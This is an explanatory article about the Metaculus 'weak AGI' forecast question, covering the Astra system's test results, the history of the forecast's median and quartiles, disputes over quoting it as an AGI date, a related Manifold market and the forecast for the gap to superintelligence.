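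Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are also relevant to the question of prior knowledge. The games were designed to be unfamiliar, so Astra could not have memorised walkthroughs of them, yet with the better harness it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This makes it more likely that Astra could learn Montezuma's Revenge without having read about it. The evidence is indirect because the ARC games are turn-based and predictable, so they don't test control of a moving character. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

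### Astra's record on the other tests

Even a perfect game result would not be enough, since one unified system has to pass all four tests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) shows how easily this requirement is overlooked. The society, which supports a research conference and a journal on the subject, published its review on 10 September, after two technology executives had made claims about AGI without naming a test. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that, for him personally, "we're there".

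The review compares Astra against many proposed tests of general intelligence. For Turing's imitation game, it gives no result for Astra and cites "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models. Those results are a sensible guide to what Astra could probably do, but GPT-4.5's result depended on its persona prompt and doesn't show how Astra would do with the same instructions, let alone against informed judges.

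The society likewise warns against crediting Astra alone for a proof that OpenAI had just announced on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, while Astra had formalised and verified it. By the same logic, Astra needs its own results on the other three Metaculus tests, alongside a complete record of the game.

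## How the forecast moved and what it measures

The weak-AGI question is still open, and most people know it by its median forecast, which has moved a long way since 2020. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median was 2050 in early 2020, with about 20 forecasters. It later moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, and the number of forecasters reached 747. The article is undated, but it mentions GPT-4 and the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted it on 18 July 2023, so it must date from that spring or early summer.

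GPT-4 can't explain the whole fall in the median forecast, because part of it came before the model's release. Forum users who followed the question reported that the median reached a low of 2032 in August 2020 and a high of 2047 in October 2021. By their account, it then dropped to 2036 in the spring of 2022, after a run of impressive research papers.

The table gives the forecast's median on various dates, with the quartiles where known. The quartiles are the dates by which the forecast gives a 25% and a 75% chance that the event will have happened.

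| When | Community median | Lower and upper quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | |
| Spring or early summer 2023 | January 2026 | |
| Mid-November 2024 | 2 October 2027 | |
| 22 December 2024 | 30 May 2027 | 29 October 2025, 30 January 2031 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 28 December 2025, 9 May 2030 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 9 January 2026, 5 June 2030 |
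| 28 October 2025 | 27 September 2027 | 9 April 2026, May 2031 |
| 4 November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 11 November 2026, March 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 (probable date) | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026, 1 November 2029 |

According to archives, the last set of figures is from either 26 July or 26 October 2026. October is more likely, judging by the number of comments on the Metaculus question. The question had 682 comments when the figures were recorded, 65 more than on 20 June. It had gained only 52 in the eight months before that, so gaining 65 in the five weeks to 26 July would have been unusually fast.

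### Why the date moved later while models improved

Between the end of August 2025 and 20 June 2026, the median forecast moved 14 months later, even though AI models improved a good deal. Almost seven months of that shift had happened by 4 November, when Anthony's question showed a median of 10 November 2027. Over the next 228 days, the median moved another 226 days later, so the expected wait stayed at about two years.

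Part of the explanation is that the median moves later as forecasters rule out dates that have passed. In late August 2025, forecasters on Anthony's question gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026. If they had ruled those dates out once that day passed and changed nothing else, the new median would be the date at which the old forecast reached 62.5%, halfway through the remaining probability. That date lies between April 2027 and June 2030, probably in 2028. The passing of time could therefore account for the whole shift, and by June 2026 it would have moved the median even later if better models had not had the opposite effect. This calculation probably overstates the effect of time, because Metaculus can still resolve the question to a date that has passed.

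The passage of time had also favored later dates before this, but the median had moved earlier. On Anthony's question, it was 30 May 2027 in December 2024 and six weeks earlier by August 2025. Until then, good news about AI was evidently enough to offset the effect of the passing months.

That may have stopped because forecasters came to doubt the models' ability. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, recalls that expectations of early AGI spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models. In the second half of the year, people's forecasts moved to later dates than before those models appeared. Wiblin is describing the general mood, not Metaculus forecasters in particular, but the timing fits. If they did lose confidence, they were probably wrong to. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts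 with 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records had all expected slower progress.

Doubt about AI's abilities explains the forecast's movement after November less well. The median for Metaculus's harder general-AI question moved slightly earlier, from June 2033 at the end of October 2025 to February 2033 on 20 June 2026. A general loss of faith in AI should have moved that date later too. The passage of time affects the weak-AGI question much more, because more of its probability lies in the near future.

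Another possible cause is doubt that anyone will run all four tests on one system and publish the results. For example, a forecaster might be 90% sure that a capable system exists and think that, if it does, there is a 40% chance that someone will publish a qualifying test within a year. The chance of both is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. If the chance of a test is again 40% in the second year, the total after two years is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6²), or about 58%. The forecaster's median is therefore more than a year away, even though they are 90% sure that a capable system exists today. Better models might raise that 90% to 99%, but this would lift the first-year figure only to just under 40%, and a fall in the chance of a test from 40% to 30% would more than cancel the gain.

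Some commenters have expressed this doubt. A trader in the Manifold market on weak AGI asked what would happen if nobody tried the Loebner silver test and experts disagreed about whether a model would pass. Such comments mostly predate the slide in the median, so the growth of this doubt in late 2025 is an inference. It would have been natural, since strong models kept coming out without anyone running the full set of tests.

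The evidence is thinnest for doubt about how Metaculus will rule. On 30 October 2025, Anthony's question carried a list of "key factors" that users had suggested and voted on. A Chinese war against Taiwan led with 27 votes, and an apparent joke about an AI attending art school in Vienna had 22. The entries on AI agents, computing contracts, and power-grid delays and export controls had one vote in total. None of the factors listed concerned the ruling. But these votes make the list a poor guide to what forecasters were thinking, and the many ambiguities in the criteria still give them good reason to worry about the ruling.

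The median can also move because the group of active forecasters changes. Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight, and an old rule of thumb among its users is that the result can shift substantially when the number of new predictions reaches the square root of the number of forecasters. With 1,700 forecasters, that is about 41 predictions.

After June 2026 the median moved almost ten months earlier, to 3 September 2027. The general-AI median moved by more than two years, to 8 November 2030, which suggests that forecasters had become more confident about ability. If the October date is right, the lower quartile of the weak-AGI forecast was already a month in the past, so forecasters were giving about a 25% chance that the question would resolve to a date that had already passed. From July 2025 to June 2026 the lower quartile had always been at least four months in the future. The Astra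 run is an obvious possible reason for the change, although some of that 25% may come from old predictions that people never updated.

### The dispute over quoting it as an AGI date

The campaign group PauseAI includes the forecast in *Timelines to AGI*, a page about how long it will take to develop AGI or superintelligent AI. The page lists a 50% chance of weak AGI by 2027 next to estimates from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who were not answering Metaculus's question. The entry keeps the word "weak" but leaves out Metaculus's four tests.

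The Decoder's description of the tests can mislead because it presents the SAT and Montezuma's Revenge as examples of a broader ability to do everything a typical college graduate finds easy. Anthony had called only his four tasks easy.

Critics object that all four tasks are short, so a system could pass every one and still be unable to replace an office worker, whose projects last for weeks. The Metaculus question would also stay open if a company automated a great deal of work with a system that nobody had adapted for a Turing test.

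A different complaint is that forecasters ignore the criteria and answer according to their own idea of AGI. One critic argued in about 2024 that a median of 2027 was evidence of this, because the limit on SAT exams and the adversarial Turing test made such an early date unreasonable. That argument is weaker now that the SAT limit has been removed, but nobody knows how many forecasters have read the question's full text. The two Metaculus medians have moved differently, which suggests that people don't answer both questions from one general feeling about AI. This doesn't show that forecasters weigh each test, since the passage of time alone could produce much of the difference.

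Defenders reply that regular Metaculus users are used to checking how a question's wording differs from its headline. They also see fixed tests as protection against shifting definitions. The Decoder mentions the "AI effect", the tendency, described by the computer scientist Larry Tesler, to reserve the term AI for whatever computers can't yet do. A list of tests written in 2020 can't shift in that way without a visible edit. Even koratkar, who thought that Operator met the purpose of the game test, accepted in *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* that forecasting criteria have to be precise.

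Other forecasts show how much the definition matters. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss a large survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They add that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They also note that AGI forecasters have no resolved forecasts to check their accuracy against. The weak-AGI question could eventually provide one, which is a good reason to keep its tests fixed.

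The question's defenders have a good case, but it doesn't justify quoting the date as a forecast of AGI in the broad sense. The median for Metaculus's general-AI question is more than three years later, and that question also has a fixed list of tests. An accurate citation would include the word "weak", mention the four tests and say when the forecast was made, since the median moved by almost ten months between June and October 2026. Ideally, it would also give the quartiles, which are still more than three years apart.

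### The Manifold market for 2025

Manifold is a prediction site where people trade mostly with play money, and the price of a "yes" share can be read as a probability. When Victor Li created the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, which implied that "yes" was slightly more likely than not. The Manifold price was 29% by 15 March 2025 and had fallen to 6% by 29 October.

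Li linked to the Metaculus question but did not adopt its criteria. He would resolve the market as "yes" if he believed a system qualified and most industry experts agreed. One trader objected that these experts would be biased in favour of their own products, and compared them to car salesmen. Another asked what would happen if experts declared weak AGI but the system definitely could not solve Montezuma's Revenge. The market would seem to resolve as "yes" under Li's stated rule, but the Metaculus question would have to resolve as "no".

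Li expected AI to reach weak AGI in time, but he bet on "no" because he doubted that the experts would recognise it. He was trading in a market that he would later judge partly on his own opinion. Even if he acted in good faith, this weakens the market and makes its price harder to read as a forecast of what AI could do.

The market was due to resolve on 1 January 2026. Given the October price, "no" is by far the more likely outcome, but the final ruling is unconfirmed. A related Metaculus question, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, resolved as "no". It would have been odd for most experts to announce weak AGI in a year when no major lab claimed AGI, though the two are not the same. The market's outcome, whether "yes" or "no", would be weak evidence about the four tests because Li's rule did not depend on them.

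### What depends on the resolution date

Forecasters score better when they put more probability near the date a question resolves to, so backdating can change who did well. If Metaculus accepted a system that someone had described in September 2026, the answer would be 7 to 21 months earlier than every median in the table from November 2024 onwards. The much-criticised median of January 2026, from the months after GPT-4's release, would have been only eight months too early. Forecasters who moved their dates later during 2025 and 2026 would score worse, even if they had correctly judged the chance of a quick ruling. Anyone who suspects that a qualifying system already exists therefore has a reason to leave some probability on past dates.

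A second Metaculus forecast, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), covers the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. The median was 42.2 months in November 2024, 29.9 in July 2025, 36.4 in early November 2025 and 28.1 in the latest figures, which had quartiles of 8.45 and 117 months.

An earlier start date would lengthen the measured gap even if superintelligence arrived at the same time. If a superintelligent system appeared in January 2030, for example, the gap would be about 28 months counting from 3 September 2027 and about 39 months counting from 23 September 2026. A forecaster on this question has to predict the official start date as well as the speed of progress after it.

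Adding the two medians gives a date for superintelligence in early January 2030, but there are good reasons not to present this as a Metaculus forecast. Medians generally can't be added this way, and the two questions have very different groups of forecasters, about 1,800 people for weak AGI and 357 for the gap. The sum also puts superintelligence ten months before Metaculus's median for the first general AI system. The robotics requirement in the general-AI question might explain some of this difference, since a superintelligent system need not be able to assemble a model car when it first appears.
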